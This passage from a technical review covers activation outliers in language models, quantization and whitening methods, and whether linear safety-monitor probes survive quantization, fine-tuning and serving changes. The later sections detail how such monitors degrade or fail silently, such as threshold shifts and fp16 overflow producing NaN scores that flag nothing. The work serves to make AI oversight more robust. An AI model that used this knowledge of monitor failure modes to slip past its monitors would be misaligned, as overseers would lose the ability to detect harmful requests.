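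*From Attention to Activation* tested this by training GPT-2 models with different optimizers. Kurtosis reached 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, both of which scale each parameter's updates separately, but only about 3 with SGD. The SGD model also predicted text worst, so it may have learned too little to develop outliers.

Other experiments answer this objection. *S2D* cites a test on a small language model in which excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed much lower with SGD. The SGD version trained about 16 times as long to reach the same loss. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* also found weaker outliers with SGD in an image classifier that both optimizers trained at similar speeds. Adam is therefore very likely the main reason large values line up with coordinates. The values can still be useful, since attention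 heads can rely on a massive activation whichever direction it points in.

### Do single coordinates mean anything?

If coordinates are special to the optimizer, they might also carry meaning. Nalagatla argues in *Bag of Dims* that they do, and that one can read features from the signs of individual coordinates without training a probe or an autoencoder. Nalagatla ran each vocabulary token by itself through four language models and checked how well the sign of each coordinate separated each of 175 word categories, such as animals or countries, from all other words.

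The best single coordinate for a category reached an average AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84, depending on the model. Counting sign agreements over many coordinates raised this to about 0.98. Randomly initialized models did much worse, so training creates the structure. But this control cannot show that the structure is specific to the original coordinates, because a category encoded along an arbitrary direction would also correlate weakly with many of them. The missing control is a random rotation of the trained model's activations. If the best rotated coordinates separated the categories just as well, the original ones would not be special.

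Nalagatla also found that the weights of a trained linear probe almost always had the same sign as their coordinates' individual relations to the category. This is expected whenever coordinates are nearly uncorrelated, whether or not they are meaningful. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, which shows that the categories need no nonlinear classifier. The comparison doesn't show whether rotation helps, because a linear probe works equally well in any rotated coordinates.

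The causal evidence also points away from single coordinates. Flipping the signs of all the coordinates for a category made the model much less likely to produce words from it. Flipping one coordinate or a small group did nothing, and the effect appeared only beyond about 200 to 500. Changing that many coordinates resembles a change along a distributed direction.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, did use random rotations as a control. They recorded the activations of 12 language models on 627 sentences. For each coordinate of one model, they found the best-matching coordinate of another on some sentences and measured the correlation on the rest. They then repeated this after rotating one model's activations.

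| Compared with | Original coordinates | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of another language model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Human brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Human brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original coordinates did better in all 12 pairs of language models, and they also better matched linguistic features such as grammatical correctness. They still fell well short of the best rotation de Varda and colleagues could find. Their advantage is small, and outliers could account for part of it. Rotation mixes a high-variance outlier coordinate into all the others, so each rotated coordinate partly tracks the outlier and may match other signals less well.

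*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. To a first approximation, their residual streams differ by a random rotation, so a coordinate in one copy has no fixed counterpart in another. This does not rule out slightly more matching coordinates than chance would produce. Coordinates are slightly more informative than random directions, but the evidence does not support using them as a ready-made dictionary. Rotating a model removes this small advantage unless one rotates the activations back before reading them.

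### Converting a probe for a rotated model

A company may train its probes on the original model and then serve a rotated version. If the served model stores Qx, a probe w trained on x must become Qw:

(Qw) · (Qx) = w · x

The constant b stays the same. Suppose x is (3, 1), w is (1, −2), and Q turns a vector (a, c) into (a + c, a − c)/√2. The original score is 3 − 2 = 1. The rotated model stores (2.83, 1.41), and the converted probe is (−0.71, 2.12), which again gives a score of 1. The unconverted probe gives 2.83 − 2.83 = 0. The rotated model still gives the same answers as before, so its output would not reveal the mistake.

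The formula for the rotated probe depends on whether activations are written as rows or columns. QuaRot writes them as rows, so a table of activations X becomes XQ and the probe's weights w become Qᵀw. If the original probe standardizes its inputs, one should fold that step into w and b before rotating the weights, by dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation and adjusting b for the means.

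A probe w that reads the stream after RMSNorm needs another correction, because the learned gains are now part of the next weight matrix in the rotated model. If g is the vector of gains, the new probe is Q(g ⊙ w), where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. For a dictionary trained on the raw residual stream, Q rotates the shared bias and every encoder and decoder direction, but the features' own biases stay the same. Steering vectors and a stored PC1 direction must also be rotated by Q.

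The same Q applies to the whole residual stream, so one matrix converts the probes for every layer. But QuaRot and SpinQuant use other rotations inside the attention and feed-forward parts, and a probe there needs the matrix used at its location. To check a conversion, one can run the same text through the original model and the rotated model before any rounding. The probe's scores should match except for tiny floating-point differences.

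## Do rescaling and separate handling of outliers help?

Rescaling in quantization does little for interpretability, because engineers choose scales that leave the model's computation unchanged. Whitening, a related step, can help an autoencoder but may also magnify noise. Handling outliers separately transfers better to interpretability, since most ways of keeping them out of the rounding have a direct counterpart for probes and dictionaries.

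### Moving the difficulty into the weights

Giving each column of activations its own scale would solve the rounding problem if hardware could use those scales efficiently. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *SmoothQuant* on OPT-66B, an open model from Meta. Rounding activations to 8 bits with one scale per token reduced average accuracy on four tasks from 69.5% to 32.9%, but with one scale per column, accuracy was 69.4%. SmoothQuant gets a similar effect by rescaling the numbers before deployment.

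A linear layer multiplies a table of activations X, with one row per token, by a weight matrix W. SmoothQuant divides column j of X by a factor sⱼ and multiplies row j of W by the same factor:

Y = XW = (X diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s) W)

Here diag(s) is a matrix with the factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The product stays the same because (xⱼ/sⱼ) · (sⱼwⱼ) = xⱼwⱼ for every coordinate. The factors are

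sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

Xiao and colleagues estimate the activation maxima from 512 sample sentences. The number α sets how much of the quantization difficulty moves from the activations into the weights. With α = 1, every activation coordinate has the same maximum, but the weights are scaled up by the full size of the outlier. Xiao and colleagues found that 0.5 works for most models and used 0.75 for GLM-130B, which has more outliers.

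This is what α = 0.5 does to an ordinary coordinate and an outlier:

| | Largest activation | Largest weight | Factor s | Activation after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coordinate | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outlier coordinate | 64 | 0.25 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The outlier was 64 times as large as the ordinary activation and is now 8 times as large. The weights started out equal and now also differ by a factor of 8. Both differences are tolerable at 8 bits, and the method preserved the accuracy of models with up to 530 billion parameters.

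Standardizing or whitening activations uses similar arithmetic for a different purpose. SmoothQuant divides activation channels by scaling factors and adjusts the next layer's weights to cancel the division. When people standardize the inputs to a probe or autoencoder, they leave its loss and penalty unchanged, so training favours a different solution.

### Which probes need adjusting

Engineers fold the division of activations into the preceding layer, so a rescaled model does not perform it at run time. In Code Llama, for example, the matrices W_gate and W_up take the same normalized vector as input, and *SmoothQuant+* (2023) describes dividing the learned gains of that normalization by s. This changes the normalized vector without changing the residual stream.

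A probe on the raw residual stream therefore needs no adjustment for the rescaling. If a probe reads the normalized vector, multiplying each of its weights by the corresponding sⱼ restores the original score. A dictionary on the normalized vector needs its encoder weights multiplied by s, and its decoder directions and shared bias divided by s.

Each normalization has its own scaling factors s, whereas one rotation matrix serves the whole residual stream. If a model is published without its factors, one can recover them by dividing the original gains by the new ones. Neuron activations can also change, because engineers can fold a factor for the input of W_down into W_up. Where a layer's input comes directly from a residual addition, Xiao and colleagues add an extra scaling to the residual branch, so a probe there needs a separate check.

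Rescaling changes the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, so probes and dictionaries trained on the rescaled vectors can differ from the old ones. In the example, rescaling reduces the outlier's square from 4,096 times an ordinary coordinate's to 64 times, which partly standardizes the coordinates. As with full standardization, a massive activation on one token can shrink that coordinate on all other tokens.

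### What whitening rewards

Whitening expresses activations in terms of their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i and FVUᵢ the fraction of it that an autoencoder leaves unexplained. The squared error is then

- without whitening: Σ λᵢ · FVUᵢ
- with whitening: Σ FVUᵢ

Suppose one component has 1,000 times the variance of another. Without whitening, missing 0.1% of the large component's variance adds as much to the loss as missing the small component entirely. Whitening gives the two components equal variance, so missing the small one then adds 1,000 times as much to the loss as missing 0.1% of the large one's variance.

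*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) compares autoencoders trained with and without whitening on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The scores below are averages over dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Sparse probing measures how well the best single feature classifies text. The next test measures how well removing features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when it predicts a profession. The last test checks whether removing the features for one class harms classification of only that class.

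| | ReLU with ℓ1 | Whitened | TopK | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 81.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| Sparse probing | 75.7% | 81.2% | 75.4% | 80.9% |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Harming only one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening raised sparse probing scores by about 5.5 points for both types of autoencoder and lowered the variance explained by about 4 points. The 372% gain for the ReLU type in the last row starts from a score near zero, and the whitened ReLU autoencoders still score below ordinary TopK ones on the last two tests. The ReLU comparison is also harder to interpret, because whitening changes the size of the coefficients that the ℓ1 penalty acts on and so may change how many features are active. TopK fixes the maximum number of active features, and for that type only sparse probing clearly improved.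 This improvement is encouraging but not decisive, because random dictionaries reportedly match trained ones on sparse probing.

It is also unclear why whitening helped. Sarawatula and Klindt write that they undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss. The error then keeps its original weighting, and whitening changes only the encoder's input and the space in which the features are sparse. So the gains may not come from the reweighting in the formula above.

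A drop in variance explained can be misleading too, because PC1 dominates that score. Delisle and Tan compared whitening with PC1 bypass, which carries PC1 outside the dictionary, at 64 coefficients in total:

| Model | Content FVU, standard | Whitened | PC1 bypass | Total FVU, whitened relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 1.13 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% | 21.8% | 21.9% | 1.05 times |
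| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 19.6% | 20.2% | 2.4 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 20.0% | 19.5% | 1.12 times |

In Qwen2.5-7B, whitening cut the content error by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its original size. Judging from these figures, about three quarters of the new total lies along PC1, where whitening reduces the training penalty for errors. The language model's loss with the reconstruction still fell from 2.505 to 2.465, the same as with bypass. In the other three models, whitening changed the content error by less than 2%, and in GPT-2 and Pythia the language model's loss rose slightly.

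Whitening resembles bypass in Qwen because Delisle and Tan add a small constant to every variance before dividing. The constant is one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. All the other directions together hold only about 0.12% of Qwen's variance, so at most a dozen of them can exceed the constant, and the rest are divided by nearly the same number. In effect, this whitening shrinks PC1 and a few other directions and leaves the others in proportion.

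### Noise in the small directions

Without such a constant, whitening magnifies the directions with the least variance, some of which may hold mostly noise. An autoencoder with 64 active features may then use some of them to reconstruct noise. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest this as a reason for their lower reconstruction scores, and propose adding a denoising step or training on the language model's prediction loss instead.

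Small variances are also hard to estimate. Sarawatula and Klindt used 32,768 activation vectors to whiten the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma-2-2B. Even if the vectors were independent and every direction had the same true variance, the estimates from that sample would range from about 0.54 to 1.6 times the true value. Probes trained on few examples may also fit noise in low-variance directions, because after whitening, a penalty on squared weights no longer falls more heavily on those directions.

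Dead features provide the clearest case for whitening. After mean-centring, Simon and colleagues still found many features dead at initialization in layers where a few directions hold nearly all the variance. They measure this with the effective rank,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of variance along component i. It equals the number of coordinates if all components vary equally, and 1 if only one varies. Below about 2% of the number of coordinates, centring often left 20% or more of the features dead:

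| Model and layer | Effective rank, share of coordinates | Dead at first | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12% | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.4% | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 46% | 32.7% | 0% | 0% |

Standardizing each coordinate lowered Evo1's share of dead features only from 73% to 49%, because the coordinates remained correlated. Simon and colleagues also tried partial whitening, which replaces each variance λ with λ^(1−a), and found no dead features in Evo1 once a reached about 0.6. At that setting, a direction that had 1,000 times the variance of another still has about 16 times the variance, so low-variance directions gain less influence than under full whitening. The language models in the study needed only centring.

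### Keeping a few coordinates out of the rounding

Separate handling leaves the outliers as they are and rounds only the rest. Dettmers and colleagues do this in LLM.int8() by splitting each matrix multiplication in two. Let O be the set of coordinates in which at least one value exceeds 6. Then

XW ≈ Σ (j in O) XⱼWⱼ + S · Σ (j not in O) X̂ⱼŴⱼ

The first sum uses 16-bit numbers. The second uses values rounded to 8 bits, marked with hats, and S converts the result back to the original scale. Removing the outlier of −67 from Dettmers's sample row brings every ordinary value back to within 0.01 of its original value. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, O has at most seven members and the split uses about 0.1% more memory. But the extra steps can slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters.

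PC1 bypass is the dictionary counterpart of LLM.int8(). Both methods keep a small, troublesome part of the activation exact and compress the rest. LLM.int8() selects whole coordinates based on the current input, while PC1 bypass uses one direction fixed in advance. Bypass therefore suits massive activations whose coordinates stay in fixed proportion to each other, but a model with several independent outlier dimensions may need more than one direction.

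### Keeping a few tokens out of the rounding

SmoothQuant and LLM.int8() target outlier dimensions. Other methods deal with massive activations, which sit on particular tokens.

Some of these methods protect the key-value cache, where a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The keys and values of sink tokens are unusually small, so a grid fitted to all tokens suits none of them well. In *KVSink*, Su and Yuan (2025) rounded the cache of LLaMA2-7B to 4 bits with step sizes fixed in advance. Leaving out the sink tokens lowered the squared error by 81% for keys and 68% for values.

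In *IntactKV* (2024), the full-precision model computes the keys and values of such tokens once, and the quantized model reuses them. A common shortcut is to protect only the first few tokens, but in one of Su and Yuan's examples the sinks were at positions 0 and 14. Su and Yuan therefore use massive activations to predict which tokens are sinks. According to the survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues, detecting sinks for each input takes extra computation and can conflict with fast attention software.

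Interpretability researchers face the same choice between dropping the first token and filtering by vector length. The extra computation matters less to them, because a monitor only has to compare each vector's length with a stored cutoff.

A filtered dictionary needs the filter in use as well as in training. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders without vectors more than ten times as long as the median, then let the reconstruction replace every activation, including the long ones:

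| Model | Language model's loss, standard | Filtered training | Content FVU on ordinary tokens, standard | Filtered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.11 | 5.32 | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.20 | 3.50 | 22.9% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.50 | 2.87 | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.04 | 3.77 | 19.8% | 19.5% |

The filtered dictionaries were trained without sink tokens, so they reconstruct them badly, which damages the model's predictions. The obvious solution is to leave the original vector in place for those tokens, as the quantization methods do. Filtering brought little benefit even on ordinary tokens, and in Qwen2.5-7B it made their reconstruction worse.

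### Giving the outliers a place to go

A third approach puts extra tokens in front of the text to absorb the outliers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PrefixQuant*, call a token an outlier if its largest value is more than 64 times the median of all tokens' largest values. In LLaMA2-7B, two tokens out of 2,048 caused about 95% of the 4-bit rounding error at the output of the second layer. Rotation alone helps only partly:

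| LLaMA2-7B, input to W_down in the second layer | Largest value | Error in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | over 1,500 | 54.63 |
| Rotation | about 15 | 7.88 |
| Rotation and prefix | about 0.07 | 0.04 |

The prefix works because only a few tokens in each text become outliers. Once the prefix tokens hold the outliers, later tokens don't become outliers. For LLaMA2-7B, the prefix consists of a full stop, a line break and the beginning-of-sequence token. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the beginning-of-sequence token alone is enough. The software stores the prefix's keys and values at full precision and reuses them for every input.

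Finding the prefix for LLaMA2-7B took 12 seconds. *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (2024) describes an earlier method that searches for the tokens one by one, then trains the prefix further to reduce both prediction loss and rounding error.

With a prefix, interpretability researchers could reliably drop tokens by position. This already works in Llama-3.1-8B when the text starts with its beginning-of-sequence token. But later tokens attend to the prefix, so adding one can change their activations. A probe should therefore be trained with the same prefix the deployed model uses.

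Vision models offer a partial test. Delisle and Tan redirected the output of 50 neurons in DINOv2 to an added token, which lowered PC1's share of the variance in the image patches from 96% to 4%. The reported FVU rose from 1.3% to 41%, close to the content FVU of 43%. The added token therefore made the reported FVU a more accurate measure of how well the content was reconstructed, but it did not make the patches easier to reconstruct.

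### What the released dictionaries show

Most researchers use published dictionaries instead of training their own. Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024) contains more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers the layers of several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Delisle and Tan tested dictionaries from six releases on Wikipedia text. The ratio in the last column is content FVU divided by total FVU, so 1 means the usual score does not understate the error on content.

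| Release | Treatment of outliers in the test | Total FVU | Content FVU | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Start and end tokens left out | 12–29% | 13–39% | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Start and end tokens left out | 5–26% | 11–36% | 2.1 |
| Llama Scope | Start and end tokens left out | 32–42% | 32–44% | 1.02 |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | Every vector scaled to length 1 | 15–18% | 15–18% | 1.03 |
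| Pythia-160M (one dictionary) | None, in texts of 2,049 tokens | 12% | 18% | 1.49 |
| Qwen-Scope | None | 6–110% | 25% to over 24,000% | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope | Vectors over 5 times the median length left out | 21–33% | 21–34% | 1.03 |

Preprocessing explains much of the gap. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the ratio is 1.03 on the scaled vectors and 10.9 on the original ones. Leaving out the start token works for Llama, where that token holds most of the outliers. It works less well for Gemma Scope 2, perhaps because Gemma 3 models can have massive activations on ordinary words too. The ratio also varies between layers, which the median doesn't show, and it reaches 1.56 in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B.

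Qwen-Scope's ratio is about 99, but its results on ordinary text, with extremely long vectors excluded, are similar to those of other releases. The ratio is high because its makers also left these vectors out of training, so the dictionaries never learned to rebuild them. Tokens with such vectors make up only 0.8% of the unfiltered test, but in an early layer they push the total error above 100%, which is worse than always returning the mean.

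*Qwen-Scope* does not state its cutoff, so users have to find one. In the early and middle layers that Delisle and Tan tested, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length removed the same tokens. In a late layer, the cutoff of 20 removed none, and PC1 still accounted for 75% of the variance. In that layer, one dictionary's reported FVU was 7% with the long vectors included and 28% with them removed, while its content FVU was about 30% either way. Content FVU, measured on the same tokens for each dictionary, is therefore a better basis for comparison.

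### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it changes | Which distortion it cures | What it may discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling (SmoothQuant) | Scale of each coordinate, with the next weights adjusted to match | Rounding error from outlier dimensions | Nothing before rounding, but weights become harder to round |
| Rotation | Coordinates in which the model stores its vectors | Rounding error from large single coordinates | The slight extra meaning of the original coordinates |
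| Mean-centring | Origin of the activations | Dead features caused by a constant offset | Nothing, if one keeps the mean |
| Standardization | Mean and scale of each coordinate | Outlier dimensions' influence on cosines and probes | Differences in scale that may matter, and it can magnify noise |
| Whitening | Scale of every principal component | PC1 dominance, and dead features when few directions vary | The priority of high-variance directions, and it can magnify noise |
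| Mixed precision | Number of bits for a few coordinates | Rounding error from outlier dimensions | Nothing, but it can be slower |
| PC1 bypass | The part of the activation that the dictionary describes | Misleading scores and unstable top features | Any features for information along PC1, such as token position |
| Dropping the first token | The tokens used | Sinks at the first position only | The first token, while later sinks remain |
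| Filtering by length | The tokens used | Sinks at any position, if the cutoff suits the layer | All information on the tokens removed |
| Sink tokens at full precision | Number of bits for a few tokens | Rounding error in the key-value cache | Nothing, if it finds every sink |
| Prefix tokens | The model's input | Outliers at unpredictable positions | None of the text, but later activations may shift |

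## Do probes keep working when the model is quantized?

Probes mostly keep working when the model is quantized. A probe trained on the original model usually ranks inputs almost as well after quantization rounds the model's weights to 4 bits or its activations to 8 bits. Fine-tuning the model degrades probes far more. However, a monitor also needs a threshold that stays valid, and measuring how well a probe ranks inputs does not test this. Probes also remain untested on models with 4-bit activations.

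### Frozen probes on changed models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and then changed the models. Each probe detects either harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or unsafe requests among similar harmless ones. It reads the residual stream at the last prompt token, in one of six layers.

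Duan tried five kinds of quantization and seven kinds of fine-tuning. Three of the quantization methods, NF4, GPTQ and AWQ, round only the weights, to 4 bits. INT8 is the LLM.int8() method described earlier, and a SmoothQuant-style method also uses 8 bits for both weights and activations. Among the fine-tuning methods, LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weight matrices, which engineers can keep separate or merge into the weights. QLoRA does the same on top of a 4-bit model.

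With five training runs per probe, this gave 2,520 combinations, or cells. AUC is another name for AUROC, the ranking measure used earlier.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| SmoothQuant-style, 8 bits | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
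| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Of the 840 quantization cells, 1.9% had a drop of 0.05 or more, and no probe fell below 0.70, the level at which Duan considers a probe unusable. Duan suggests that quantization does less harm than fine-tuning because it is designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

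The 1.9% is less certain than it would be if the 840 cells were independent. They cover only 168 combinations of model, monitor, update and layer, each with five training runs that share most of their examples. The 1.9% is 16 cells, which could come from as few as five combinations.

The tests were also a fairly mild check of the problems outliers can cause, because both methods that round activations limit those problems. LLM.int8() keeps outlier coordinates in 16 bits, and SmoothQuant shrinks them before rounding. The residual stream, which the probes read, normally stays in 16 bits in all five methods, so the probes' inputs carry errors from earlier layers but are not themselves rounded to a coarse grid.

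### What AUC leaves out

A deployed monitor has to work at a low false-positive rate, because most of its traffic is harmless. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate measures this as the share of harmful inputs the probe catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can change little even when recall drops at the strict ones.

Duan measured this recall but reports it only by monitor, pooled over all updates:

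| Monitor | AUC on the original model | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Unsafe requests among similar harmless ones | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

Two thirds of these cells are for fine-tuned models, so the table doesn't show what quantization does to recall. Still, it shows that a small change in AUC can accompany a much larger loss of recall, as with the high-stakes monitor. The recall figures are also noisy, because the test set for harmful requests has about 150 harmless prompts and a 1% false-positive rate therefore allows only one or two false alarms.

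Quantization could also shift every score by the same amount. Suppose three harmful prompts score 3, 2 and 1, the harmless ones score below 0, and the threshold is 0.5. If every score falls by 1, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the third harmful prompt falls below the threshold and the probe misses it. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate would also stay the same if one chooses a new threshold for the quantized model.

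*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) gives a larger example with artificial data. A uniform shift lowered accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0% but left AUC unchanged. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When the signal instead became weaker relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37%.

To tell these cases apart, Varshney recommends running the same inputs through both models and regressing the quantized model's scores on the original's. A slope of 1 with a nonzero intercept indicates a shift, while a slope below 1 suggests a weaker signal. The example shows a change that AUC can miss, but it doesn't show how often quantization causes that change.

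### Repairing a probe without labels

When fine-tuning breaks a probe, the information it detected is usually still in the activations, but the probe's direction no longer matches it. Duan trained new probes on the changed activations in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

This suggests a repair that takes less work than collecting new labels. One can run the same unlabelled prompts through the original and changed models, then fit a matrix A that maps the new activations back to the old ones. The frozen probe then takes Aφ′(x) as input, where φ′(x) is the new activation for input x. The same matrix works for all probes at that layer.

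Duan tested this repair on 216 cells, and it worked in all 111 that needed it. Success only required recovering half of the lost AUC or getting back above 0.70, but the average results were much better than that. The personal-information probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC, and the repair brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Mismatching the prompts or using a random rotation made the probes worse, so the repair depends on the right correspondence between activations.

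All the updates Duan names in this test are fine-tuning. The method should also work for quantization, where there is usually less to repair, but it requires access to the original model. No fitting is necessary for a rotated model, because the rotation matrix gives the exact conversion.

### Greater sensitivity in a smaller model

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, repeated part of Duan's test on two sizes of Qwen2.5. Their probes distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that look similar. The table gives the change in AUC in points, where 100 points is a perfect score:

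| Model | Quantization | Ordinary probe | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | NF4 | −3.6 | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | INT8 | −2.3 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NF4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | INT8 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model are consistent with Duan's. The smaller model is more sensitive, but the first two columns of results are averages over six layers, and Bakker and Louizos found that the loss is concentrated in one of them. If the other five layers did not change at all, the probe in that layer lost about 22 points under NF4 and 14 under INT8, which would ruin a monitor that relied on that probe.

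The INT8 loss is surprisingly large, given that 8-bit rounding is much finer than 4-bit rounding. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Varshney found that the relative error in the weights was 17 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4. Something about that layer seems to matter more than the amount of rounding. Outliers are one possible cause, but the experiment did not test this.

The anchored probes read the angles between an input's activation and the activations of a fixed set of example prompts, the anchors. The six-layer version joins the activations from all six layers into one vector before computing the angles. Quantization barely affects this version, but the one-layer version is not much better than an ordinary probe, so most of the benefit seems to come from combining layers. The comparison does not include an ordinary probe on the six layers combined, so it can't show whether the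 anchors are needed.

Fine-tuning again hurt probe performance more than quantization did. Ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points on the smaller model and 5 to 8 on the larger one.

### The same model on a different server

Activations can change even if the weights stay the same. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on traffic. In common GPU software, the batch size affects the order in which floating-point numbers are added, and a different order gives slightly different sums.

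*Same Probe, Different Numbers* measures how batch size and number format affect probes' verdicts. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with three batch sizes and three number formats (32-bit floats and the 16-bit formats bf16 and fp16). It trained 768 probes to recognise positive film reviews or spam messages, then compared their verdicts on the same input in two different runs. In each run, the model also generated 20 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token.

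| Where the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all inputs | Both runs generated the same tokens | Generated tokens differed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

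Only 0.076% of the probe's verdicts changed at the prompt, where both runs had identical text. The rate was much higher later because the generated texts diverged. In bf16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the 20th token a quarter of the runs had different tokens. The probe is then applied to different text, so a different verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. With 32-bit floats, changing only the batch size altered none of the 201,960 verdicts.

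Most of these changes cancel out in average accuracy because they go in both directions. If 14 of 1,000 verdicts change from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong, 27 verdicts have changed, but accuracy has risen by only 0.1 points. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts went from negative to positive and 6,813 from positive to negative. AUC changed by at most 0.05 points, so the changes mostly affected inputs near the threshold.

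As a result, a monitor that reads generated text may flag a request at one time and not at another, depending on how busy the server is. Operators can avoid this by using software that keeps the order of addition fixed, or by running the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before the probe reads it.

These results transfer only partly to quantization. Each floating-point number has its own exponent, so its rounding error depends on its own size, not its neighbours'. In bf16, a massive activation of 2,557 is rounded to the nearest 16, while a value of 0.2 beside it is rounded to the nearest 0.001. On a quantization grid with a shared step size, the large value would make the step so big that the small one rounded to zero. The study therefore shows that probes tolerate small rounding errors, but it doesn't test the large errors that outliers cause under quantization.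 Its probes also detected sentiment and spam, which are easier to detect than most targets of a safety monitor.

### When activations exceed the number format

One configuration, Gemma-3-4B in fp16, failed completely. fp16 rounds more finely than bf16, and changing the batch size disturbs its activations about eight times less. But the largest value fp16 can hold is 65,504, and Gemma-3-4B's residual stream exceeds that. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports that every fp16 activation in three of the four layers tested was undefined, for every dataset and batch size, and so were all the predictions.

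A value above the limit becomes infinity. Normalization then divides infinity by infinity, which is undefined, so the computer stores NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. One affected token corrupts the tokens after it, because attention adds up contributions from all earlier tokens, and even zero times NaN is NaN.

This is the clearest case of large activations directly breaking a probe. The probe could also fail silently, because under the usual floating-point rules "NaN is greater than the threshold" is false, so a monitor that flags high scores would flag nothing. Someone would probably notice, since the model's own output is useless in this state. But a team that reads activations from a separate copy of the model could miss the failure, and should check for NaNs explicitly.

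Running the model in bf16 prevents the overflow, because bf16 has nearly the same range as 32-bit floats. Rounding the weights does not prevent it, since the activations keep their size. Dividing the whole residual stream by a constant can also prevent it, and RMSNorm cancels the division almost exactly. A probe on the raw stream would then need its weights multiplied by the same constant.

### Why probes may survive rounding

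A linear probe adds up thousands of coordinates, so small errors can partly cancel. If rounding adds an error eⱼ to coordinate j, the score changes by

w · e = Σ wⱼeⱼ

If a probe has 4,096 weights of magnitude 0.01 and quantization adds an error of magnitude 0.05 to each coordinate, each error changes the probe's score by 0.0005. If all the errors push the score the same way, it changes by 4,096 × 0.0005 ≈ 2. If their signs are random and independent, the typical change is √4,096 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.03, which is 64 times smaller. A real difference between two classes shifts the coordinates consistently in the direction of the weights, so its effects on the score don't cancel.

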